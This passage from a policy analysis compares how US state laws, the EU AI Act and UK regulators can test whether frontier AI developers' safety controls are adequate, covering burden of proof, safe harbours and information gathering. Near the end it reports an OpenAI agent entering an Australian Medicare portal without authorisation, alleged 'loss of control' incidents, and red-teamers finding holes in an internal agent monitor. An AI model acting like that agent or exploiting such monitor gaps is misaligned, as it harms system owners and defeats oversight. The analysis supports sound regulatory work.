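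The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes this mainly an audit of compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given real authority to carry out the framework. This assessment comes closer to a test of whether the controls are adequate than anything in the other two state laws. For instance, an auditor could report that D's head of safety has no power to delay a release.

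However, a poor assessment has no automatic legal consequence. D breaks the law if it fails to have the audit done, but the penalty section does not mention weak internal controls. The attorney general could use the report to find where D had broken its own framework, and D would find it harder to make reassuring public statements that the auditor had contradicted. If D had not broken its framework and made no such statements, it could publish the criticism and leave its controls unchanged.

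The auditor will also see more than the state. D must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although it may require the auditor to read them on D's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, D publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even when those officials ask for the report, the Act lets D redact trade secrets and details that could compromise security, which may well include the passages about how the filter fails.

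### California's 2026 laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI companies. Neither requires a developer to let anyone check it.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must set criteria for their competence and independence, and procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require a developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

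An earlier version of the law went further by proposing a state commission that would publish minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for auditors to apply, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law instead has working groups that will help identify standards, and the agency will report their findings to the legislature.

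SB 813 also lacks the main incentive in Ball's proposal for private certification, protection for certified developers from some claims for damages. If somebody sues D over harm from its model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Victims therefore keep their claims, but D has only a modest reason to pay for an audit.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor. These rules may eventually make audits more trustworthy, but Illinois's compulsory audits begin a year before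 California's registry has to open, so the first auditors of frontier developers will probably work without it.

### The European Union's duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act itself specifies what developers must do. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical equipment that holds it.

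The cybersecurity duty expressly sets an adequacy standard, but the duty to mitigate does not state how far a company must reduce a risk. CSET found the practical meaning of the duty to mitigate unclear for this reason. D might argue that any filter complies because it mitigates the risk to some extent. The Commission has good reason to reject that reading, which would make the duty nearly worthless, but the Act provides no number or test to replace it.

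The voluntary Code of Practice fills much of the gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments, ranging from identifying risks to reporting accidents. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its safeguards must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, in which users word requests to get round a model's restrictions. D could not satisfy these commitments by following a plan that left its filter easy to defeat.

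Signing the code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies by adequate alternative means. For signatories, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether they adhere to the code. In California, the same approach would limit officials to enforcing promises the company wrote itself. The European code itself contains the commitments to acceptable risk and robust safeguards, although each signatory still sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

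Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can require access to the model and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

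The Commission's power over mitigations matters most for ensuring that risk controls are adequate. When an evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to implement mitigation measures. The Act also lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making such a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

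Suppose the Commission's experts get past D's filter in several ways, and D's documents show that the $30 million improvement would have stopped most of them. The Commission could ask D to make the improvement without first finding that D had broken a promise. It would not have to establish exactly how likely a catastrophe was, because a substantiated concern requires less. But it would first have to carry out the evaluation, which takes expertise and time, and D may have replaced the model by then. The powers are also only months old, so courts have not yet settled how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated" or how far officials may question D's own view of acceptable risk.

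### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Since a 2023 white paper, UK governments have instead asked existing regulators to apply their own laws to AI in the sectors they supervise. D could train and release a frontier model in London with no statutory duty to publish a safety framework. The AI Security Institute might test the model, but only with D's agreement.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can enforce outcome-based duties within one sector, financial services. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results their customers get and act when these are poor. The FCA judges firms by what it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm, so a bad outcome for one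 customer does not by itself prove a breach. A separate Principle requires adequate risk management systems, so the FCA can act on weak controls before customers lose money.

The FCA relies on these duties instead of writing special rules for AI. If a bank used D's model to answer questions from customers in debt, the FCA could ask how the bank had tested the answers, what it did about complaints and which senior manager was responsible. It could find the bank's controls inadequate even if the bank had followed all its own procedures, a power that no American state has over frontier developers.

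But the duty falls on the bank, which may be unable to inspect or change the model. The duty does not apply to D unless D itself provides regulated financial services, and the FCA has no general authority over whether a model helps people to make weapons. The regime for critical third parties partly fills this gap. It allows the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and regulators can then make rules for those suppliers and investigate them. The regime concerns the resilience of services to finance, so even if the Treasury designated D, regulators would examine outages and disruption to banks, and D's biological-weapons filter would remain outside the regime's purpose.

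In January 2026 the FCA began a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives. The Mills Review was to consider how AI might change firms, markets and consumers' behaviour by 2030 and beyond, and how regulators might need to adapt, and to report to the FCA's board in the summer. It addresses a difficulty for outcome-based duties, since no single firm may be clearly responsible for the result when an AI agent moves a customer's money between banks. The FCA can respond by changing its rules and guidance for the firms it regulates, but only Parliament can extend its authority to frontier developers in general.

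### Whether any law requires adequate safety practices

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks of frontier AI adequately. The group wants stricter federal regulation and has an interest in presenting existing law as weak.

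The American frontier statutes do not make poor safeguards a violation in themselves. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act penalize broken promises, missing documents and misleading statements, and SB 315 penalizes these and a missing audit. The attorney general may have a case against a developer with poor safeguards if the developer also breaks one of these provisions. The repeal of New York's original test supports this reading, because lawmakers had an adequacy standard in a signed statute and removed it before it took effect.

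In the United States, all three laws still leave other legal duties in place, and ordinary negligence law can require a company to take reasonable care. A court could find in a negligence case that D's filter was inadequate. But an injured person would normally bring that claim after the harm, so it gives a regulator no way to improve the filter beforehand.

The claim does not hold worldwide. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and mitigation of systemic risks, and the Commission can ask for better safeguards. It is uncertain how firmly the Commission will use these powers or how it will interpret the duty to mitigate, but both the powers and the duty are already law. The Act also covers American developers that sell in Europe. D may therefore have to defend its filter's adequacy to the Commission, while California officials can ask only whether D followed its framework.

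The US federal government has also controlled some releases without an adequacy statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group's later publication, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If this account is correct, officials are already judging whether particular models are safe enough, without a published standard that a developer could prepare for or a court could readily apply.

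### Proposals for an adequacy test

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts sharing the core priorities of the three enacted state laws. More laws of this kind would require developers to follow their frameworks in more states, but would not require the frameworks to be adequate. Some federal proposals would add that requirement.

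The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress, would license independent verification organisations to examine the frameworks of very large developers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that these organisations would assess whether each framework, "when followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk". This contradicts, or at least casts serious doubt on, the second half of the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation. King favours the bill because it can adapt as AI and good practice change, which would be harder if Congress wrote detailed technical standards into the law.

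Under such a law, D could no longer satisfy the authorities by keeping weak promises, because an outsider would first have to find the promises adequate. The remaining weakness is that a good framework does not guarantee a good decision about a particular model. In a statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the Obernolte–Trahan bill left companies to weigh the benefits of deploying a high-risk model against the drawbacks, although they have strong incentives to release it. The group credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. An approved framework might tell D to weigh risk against benefit, and D might then do so too generously for the $30 million improvement. The value of the adequacy test would depend on whether the verifier or the government could overrule that judgement in time.

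*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article, describes its writers' federal proposal, which divides the work in a similar way. Developers would publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, and independent verification organisations would review whether their safety practices were "real and effective". State attorneys general who chose to join the scheme could see the developers' reports and act against violations. Effectiveness is a more demanding standard than compliance, but it will matter only if a finding of ineffectiveness has a legal consequence, which the Illinois audit lacks.

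Americans for Responsible Innovation wants government to set the standard itself. Developers could advise on the rules but not write them, and a federal agency would penalise companies that failed to evaluate and address frontier risks adequately. Models would have to pass an evaluation before release, and officials could use a defined procedure to restrict or pause those that broke the standards or posed substantial risks. Government would also do the independent checking at first, because the group believes that no private market can do it yet. This is a sensible response to the danger that developers will choose lenient verifiers, but it depends on the agency recruiting enough people who understand the models and writing standards that remain useful after the models change.

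Americans for Responsible Innovation's full plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), proposes a federal law that would cover only a handful of well-resourced developers and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A company that complied with the federal law would also satisfy any equivalent or less demanding state requirement, but states could still demand more. If a federal law instead displaced the state laws without its own adequacy test, regulators would have less to enforce than they do now.

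### What each law lets a regulator challenge

Only the European Commission and the FCA can challenge adequacy directly, and the FCA can do so only for financial firms.

| Law and enforcer | Start of main duties | Adherence | Disclosure and false statements | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (attorney general) | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, except indirectly through misleading claims or the developer's own wording |
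| New York RAISE Act, as amended (attorney general; a new state office handles filings and rules) | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No; the amendment removed the "unreasonable risk" test |
| Illinois SB 315 (attorney general) | Framework and audit, January 2028 | Yes, with a yearly audit | Yes | No; the auditor assesses internal controls, but weak controls are not a violation |
| California SB 813 (Government Operations Agency) | Designation criteria due by January 2028 | No duty on developers | Yearly reports from designated verifiers only | No; developers need not hire a verifier |
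| California AB 1405 (Government Operations Agency) | Auditor registration, January 2029 | No duty on developers | Duties on auditors only | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (European Commission) | Duties, August 2025; enforcement powers, August 2026 | Yes, as evidence of compliance with the Act | Yes | Yes, including requests for mitigation after an evaluation |
| UK financial rules (FCA) | Consumer Duty, July 2023 | For regulated financial firms | For regulated financial firms | Yes for financial firms that use AI; no general power over frontier developers |

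## Wording the duty and placing the burden of proof

A legislature that wants to add an adequacy test to a law like California's must decide how demanding to make the test and who has to prove that a developer passed or failed it. The party with this burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about AI risk controls may often be inconclusive, because no test can show exactly how much a filter reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

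### From an absolute duty to reasonable care

Under the earlier outcome-based sample clause, a developer "shall ensure" that no model it releases gives material help with a biological weapon. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its staff in *Proving the offence* that courts read "shall" as creating an absolute obligation, and that a defendant cannot argue that compliance was difficult or even impossible. A regulator would have to prove only that the model gave the help. Developer D's spending on its filter and the care its engineers took would not affect whether it had broken the law.

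Absolute wording works for acts that a company fully controls, such as keeping logs. But no developer can guarantee that a filter will never fail. An absolute duty to prevent such failures would eventually put almost every developer in breach, and officials would in effect decide which of them deserved punishment.

Drafters can soften the duty by adding a qualification. If a company must do something "so far as is practicable", it has to take the necessary measures that current knowledge makes possible, whatever they cost. D's engineers know how to make the $30 million improvement, so D would probably have to make it. "So far as is reasonably practicable" is less strict. It lets the company weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, but the company may skip a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

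A duty of reasonable care balances the two sides more evenly. The American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in 1947. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability.

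Under this standard, D could not defend itself just by showing that no competitor had made the improvement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could also treat voluntary standards, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, as evidence of reasonable practice.

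European laws often require "appropriate" measures. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires organisations to have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. "Appropriate" leaves courts more freedom than "reasonably practicable" because it does not specify how much weight to give cost.

### Britain's reversed burden

Britain's main workplace safety law, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the safety of their employees and of other people their business may affect. Ordinarily, the prosecution would have to prove that the employer could reasonably have done more, but section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government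 to put this burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975).

The leading case, *R v Chargot*, arose from the death of Shaun Riley, a dumper truck driver, in January 2003. *Sweet tangerine* (2011), in Solicitors Journal, recounts that there were no witnesses and that how the accident happened remained unknown. The companies accused over his death argued that the prosecution had to prove particular acts or omissions, according to *R v Chargot*, an account by the law firm CMS. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that argument. The prosecution had only to prove that the companies had not achieved safety, the result the Act describes. The companies then had to show that they had managed the risk so far as was reasonably practicable.

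A rule like this would help an AI regulator that can see a failure but cannot explain it. If D's model had given a terrorist working instructions, officials would not need to establish which part of the filter had failed.

The rule is less helpful before anyone is injured. The prosecution can still bring a case because, as HSE's *Drafting informations* explains, the offence is exposing people to risk. But the same guidance quotes Lord Hope's warning in *Chargot* that only after an injury will the facts "speak for themselves". Without an injury, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the defendant breached the duty.

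The risk must also be real. In *R v Porter*, earlier in 2008, the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction over a small child's fall on playground steps. According to 9SJS, a barristers' chambers, the court held that the law covers real risks and excludes "hypothetical or fanciful" ones.

Under a British-style law, the regulator would first have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that D's release exposed people to a real risk. A specialist who got past the filter would be a good witness, but D could reply that nobody could have made a weapon from the answers the specialist obtained, and the regulator would have to disprove that. Section 40 shifts the burden to D only on the later question of whether D could reasonably have done more.

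### Europe's burden on data controllers

In July 2019 the media reported that someone had broken into the computer systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. Personal data on millions of people had appeared on the internet, according to *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A claim for damages under the GDPR reached Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court, which referred the case, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), to the CJEU.

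The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that a data breach does not in itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate, but that the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must prove that they were appropriate. As *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) points out, courts must assess the measures in substance. According to a summary by ICLR, a publisher of law reports, a court must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had on security. A well-written policy is therefore not enough. The CJEU added that an expert report is not always necessary and sufficient proof, so a controller cannot settle the question simply by commissioning a favourable one.

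Under the ruling, a hack is not initial evidence of a breach, as an accident at work is under *Chargot*, and this helps defendants. The ruling is less favourable to them than *Chargot* in that the claimant does not have to show what was wrong with the security. If the same rule applied to D and someone stole its model weights, the theft would not prove that D had protected them badly, but D would still have to produce evidence that its protection suited the risk.

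It is unclear whether the ruling applies beyond claims for damages. Chambers' *Liability for data breaches and the recognition of non material damage*, an article from a legal publisher, notes that the CJEU was dealing with such a claim. But the judges based the burden on articles of the GDPR that they considered "a rule of general application", so a data protection authority could argue that the same burden applies in enforcement. However, a large fine raises questions about the rights of the accused that a damages claim does not. The AI Act already puts a similar burden on developers of general-purpose models who decline to sign the Code of Practice.

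### When "reasonable" is too vague for an order

A broad standard can cause a different problem when a regulator copies it from a statute into an order against one company. At LabMD, an American medical laboratory, file-sharing software on a work computer exposed the personal information of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair business practices, ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

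A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's order in *LabMD v FTC* (2018). The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laboratory's poor security was an unfair practice. They objected that the order did not tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the FTC later accused the company of disobeying, another judge would have to hear rival experts argue over whether a reasonable programme included some measure the order never mentioned. After several such hearings, that judge would in effect be managing the company's security.

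The decision did not invalidate the statutory duty behind the order. It directly binds courts in only three states, though a company that does business nationwide can usually challenge an FTC order there. A drafter can therefore keep a broad standard in the statute but should give the regulator the power and staff to turn it into specific instructions. An order requiring D to "maintain a reasonable filter" would invite the same challenge as LabMD's, while an order to make the $30 million improvement by a fixed date would at least specify what D must do.

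### How guidance turns a result into due diligence

A company can face a lower standard in practice than the one in the statute. Reed and colleagues, whose research received funding from Microsoft, describe how this happens to outcome-based duties in data protection and British financial regulation. Such duties look absolute, and data protection authorities have sometimes treated them that way. For instance, the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence.

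Reed and colleagues argue that regulators then weaken the duty in two ways. First, regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies state or imply that a company that followed it will only have to correct the failure going forward. Second, regulators mainly ask companies to set up governance systems, meaning procedures for identifying and controlling risks. Because these systems can reduce failures but not eliminate them, a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues conclude that these practices together produce a standard of "due diligence", which is higher than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

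Suppose official guidance recommends that outside specialists test a filter before each release. Developer D follows the guidance, but its model still helps an attacker later. D has breached the statute as worded, but under the enforcement policy the regulator might only instruct it to repair the filter.

The argument is plausible, but its evidence is published policies and the incentives they create, not a count of what regulators did in comparable cases. Part of the GDPR was also never as absolute as the paper suggests, because its security duty has always required only "appropriate" measures. Some softening is probably desirable, since few people would want to punish a careful company as heavily as a reckless one. If lawmakers want to preserve the stricter duty, they can write the law so that following guidance reduces the penalty but does not prevent a finding of breach. The regulator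 could then still order improvements.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour turns this informal leniency into a legal right. It treats a company that follows a specified standard as having met its duty, or protects it from some forms of liability. The AI Act contains one for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Once European technical standards exist, a developer that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act.

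A safe harbour has the advantages of a precise rule, because D and the regulator could both work from a list instead of arguing about what a reasonable developer does. This certainty is especially valuable for AI, where experts disagree so much.

However, D would have little legal reason to do more than the list required. If the standard described the filters of 2026, D could refuse to adopt a better filter in 2027 and keep its legal protection, even if its own engineers had pointed out the weakness in the old ones. Companies that had already paid to meet the old standard would also have an interest in keeping it. Similarly, Reed and colleagues expect the AI Act's detailed process requirements to encourage box-ticking.

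Limits on liability can have the same effect. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of US nuclear operators for accidents. They think a cap could encourage developers to adopt rigorous standards, but acknowledge that the cap does not limit the risk of harm.

British workplace law is less rigid. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, if the prosecution proves that a company did not follow a relevant part of an approved code of practice, the court treats this as proof of a breach unless the company shows that it met the requirement in another way. D could replace a technique in the code with a better one if it could prove that the replacement was good enough. The section does not make following the code a complete defence.

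If legislators do want a safe harbour for frontier developers, they could make the protection expire after a year and exclude any weakness that the company knew about. A company would then lose protection for any weakness its engineers had warned about in writing, which would tempt managers to discourage such warnings. The exclusion would therefore work best alongside a separate duty to record every improvement that staff propose.

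### Who wins over the $30 million improvement

Suppose a regulator challenges D's refusal to improve its filter. Both sides accept that an attack carried out with the model's help would cause $10 billion of harm. D's experts estimate that the improvement would reduce the probability of such an attack by 0.05 percentage points, while the regulator's experts estimate 0.5. Leaving aside the cost of delay for now, multiplying each estimate by $10 billion puts the value of the improvement at between $5 million and $50 million.

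Under a duty of reasonable care, D is in breach if the improvement was worth more than its $30 million cost. This requires a reduction of more than 0.3 percentage points, which is within the disputed range. Further tests could show how often specialists get past each version of the filter, but not how many capable people will try to misuse the model or how many of those would go on to build a weapon. If the court finds neither estimate more convincing, the outcome depends only on who bears the burden of proof. The regulator loses if it has to prove that the reduction was above 0.3 points, and D loses if it has to prove that the reduction was no higher than that.

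A court could try to avoid this by treating every figure in the range as equally likely, but the range reflects a disagreement between experts, and nothing in the evidence supports that assumption. If the court did make it, there would be a 56 per cent chance that the reduction was below 0.3 points, and D would win on the balance of probabilities whoever had the burden.

The table shows how the wording changes the result. In it, a cost counts as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, a figure chosen only for illustration.

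| Wording of the duty | When D is in breach | Result if the whole range stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | The improvement was worth more than $30 million (a reduction above 0.3 points) | The burden of proof decides |
| So far as is reasonably practicable | It was worth more than $10 million (above 0.1 points) | The burden decides, but only the lowest ninth of the range favours D |
| So far as is practicable | The improvement was possible and necessary to reduce the risk | D is in breach |
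| Absolute | The model gave material help | The improvement is irrelevant |

"Appropriate" has no row because a court could place the threshold at either of the first two levels, or somewhere else.

Other assumptions can matter as much as the burden of proof. If the delay would have cost D another $40 million, the total cost of $70 million would exceed even the highest estimate of the benefit, and D would win under reasonable care whoever had the burden. Under the threefold test, D would have had to make the improvement if it was worth more than about $23 million, so the burden would again decide the case. Only D can document the cost of a delay, which is a good reason to make D prove it even if the regulator must prove everything else. If the harm were $100 billion, the improvement would be worth between $50 million and $500 million, and its $30 million price would be too low to excuse D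 under any of these standards.

### Objections to reversing the burden

The most obvious objection to section 40 is that the state should prove its accusations. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted that the section makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", as Green and Moody (2021) report in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*. But the court found the section justified, necessary and proportionate, because employers had chosen to engage in a business and were in charge of it. They also knew the relevant facts, and the prosecution might struggle without those facts in complicated and serious cases. The court also took into account that employers would not face prison.

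The blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes Lord Hope's defence of the section in *Chargot*. He thought employers were more like dealers in branded goods, who can reasonably be expected to take some care about where the goods came from, than like people caught carrying drugs, who may have no idea what is in the bag.

D is like the dealer in most respects, because it chose its business, designed the filter and holds the records. But developers do not fully understand how their models behave, and in that respect D is more like the person with the bag. The argument from superior knowledge is therefore strong in disputes about what D's engineers proposed, what it would have cost and why D refused, but weaker in disputes about what the model might do.

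The court's point about prison is also weaker now. Henderson Chambers, the barristers' chambers where Green and Moody's article appeared, reports that around 8 per cent of convictions of individuals in 2019/20 led to immediate custody. A company and an individual challenged section 40 again in 2021, but the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Drafters of an AI law could avoid much of this difficulty by reversing the burden of proof only for civil penalties and orders against companies.

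A milder option is an evidential burden, under which D would have to produce enough evidence to make its defence a live issue and the regulator would then have to disprove it. According to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, a Crown Court judge once read section 40 this way, although the court in *Davies* later rejected that reading. An evidential burden would force D to explain its refusal, but it would not help the regulator in the $30 million case, because D would win if the estimates remained inconclusive.

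Critics can also object that a reversed burden requires a company to prove a negative. The company would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more, and the list of conceivable measures is endless. This objection is especially strong for AI because, if no test can fully verify a filter, even the most careful developer could breach a general duty to prove that its filter is adequate.

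British prosecutors reduce the problem by presenting their own evidence of what the defendant could reasonably have done. HSE recommends this even though section 40 does not require it, partly because the prosecution may have no later opportunity to present it. An AI statute could make the practice compulsory by requiring the regulator to name a measure and show that it was available and likely to reduce a real risk. D would then have to prove that the cost was too high. It would have to answer a specific proposal, such as the $30 million improvement, but would not have to prove that its whole system was safe.

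Finally, a company that loses whenever the evidence is unclear may become too cautious. D might buy controls of little value, withhold useful models or produce paperwork mainly for a future trial. The reasonably practicable standard is meant to prevent this by letting D refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but D has to prove the disproportion, which may be impossible for the same reason that the regulator could not prove the benefit. The statute should at least let D count the public benefits that a delay would postpone, such as help with medical research.

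Leaving the burden on the regulator creates a different bad incentive. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its systems closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim that it did not know of a problem. A company may therefore prefer not to know. If the burden were reversed, ignorance would no longer protect D, because D could not prove its defence without records of the risk and of the options it had considered.

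## Getting information from inside the company

A regulator can challenge Developer D's refusal to improve its filter only if it knows that D's engineers proposed the improvement. Nobody could learn that by testing the model from outside. Officials have to get the information from D, by methods that range from reading what D files to working in its offices. D can influence what they learn by any of these methods, although some are harder for it to control than others.

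### Reports that the company writes

Filed reports require little work from officials and give the company the most control over what officials learn. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a single document that the company designed to meet the baseline requirements of several frontier AI laws. It covers OpenAI's processes for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An official can learn from such a document which controls a company claims to have. But D could truthfully report that its filter blocks 96 per cent of the test requests and leave out the $30 million improvement. Standard forms would let officials compare D with its competitors, though D would soon learn which figures the officials cared about.

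Incident reports are more revealing, because they describe a control that has already failed. They work only if the company notices the event, decides it must report it and does so promptly. An OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report only months later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. Until a report arrives, officials who have not spotted the intrusion themselves cannot close the security gap or find out what the agent saw.

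A legal deadline might not have helped. California's 15-day limit runs from the developer's discovery of an incident and applies mainly to events involving injury, death or a heightened risk of catastrophe. If an agent entered a health portal but injured nobody, the deadline might never apply, and a report to California would not warn anyone in Australia. A legislature could instead require companies to report any unauthorised access by an AI agent within a set time of their own logs recording it, and to tell the system's owner directly.

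Such a broad duty would produce many more reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, he alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that figure is even roughly right for one company, a regulator would need staff to separate serious reports from trivial ones.

### Questions that the company has to answer

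Regulators can demand documents that D's staff wrote for each other, including the engineers' proposal, their cost estimate and the minutes of the meeting where the proposal was rejected. People tend to be franker in such papers than in a report to the government. However, an official has to know roughly what to ask for, and staff who expect a demand may stop writing things down. For this reason, financial regulators forbid bankers to do business on private messaging apps. American regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion since 2021 for failing to keep such messages.

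Officials may also get more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

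Interviews can reveal things that an official did not know to ask for. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a bank supervisor asking, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An official could ask D's filter team what they would fix first if they had more money, and they would probably name the $30 million improvement. D could limit what officials learn by choosing who attends and sending a lawyer with them. Officials therefore need the right to choose interviewees from the staff list and meet them alone.

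An official who sat in on D's release meeting could see how managers respond to an engineer's warning, an exchange that may be recorded in the minutes only as "risks were discussed". But managers who expect the official can settle the matter the day before.

A live feed from D's monitoring systems would show how many requests the filter blocks, how often agents trigger alarms and how quickly staff respond. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers, already uses algorithms to search transaction reports for signs of market manipulation. It can do so because every trade has a price, a quantity and a time. A count of blocked requests is harder to interpret. It may rise because more people are attacking the filter or because D has made the filter stricter.

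A feed also misses whatever the company's own system misses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. An official relying on that system's alarms would have missed anything that exploited them.

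### Wills's case for supervision

Wills argues that powers to gather information work best when the officials who hold them also have discretion to act on what they find. Under his proposal, a law would prohibit companies from activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and ask for more information if something worried them. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Supervisors could also treat cooperative companies more lightly, which would give companies a reason to be open.

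The proposal also addresses unreleased models. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months, and its staff may know of new capabilities long before any announcement. A regulator that acts only at release would learn of them too late.

Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where three conditions hold: no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is the easiest to dispute, because governments have barely tried the alternatives. If compulsory audits or liability for damages turned out to work well enough, frontier AI would not meet that condition.

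Supervision is most intensive in banking and nuclear power, where the same officials watch the same company all the time. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. The teams also occasionally examine a single subject in detail. Because they stay with one bank, they learn how it works and whom to ask.

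The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at the country's 54 nuclear power plants. Plant owners must give them office space and immediate access, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

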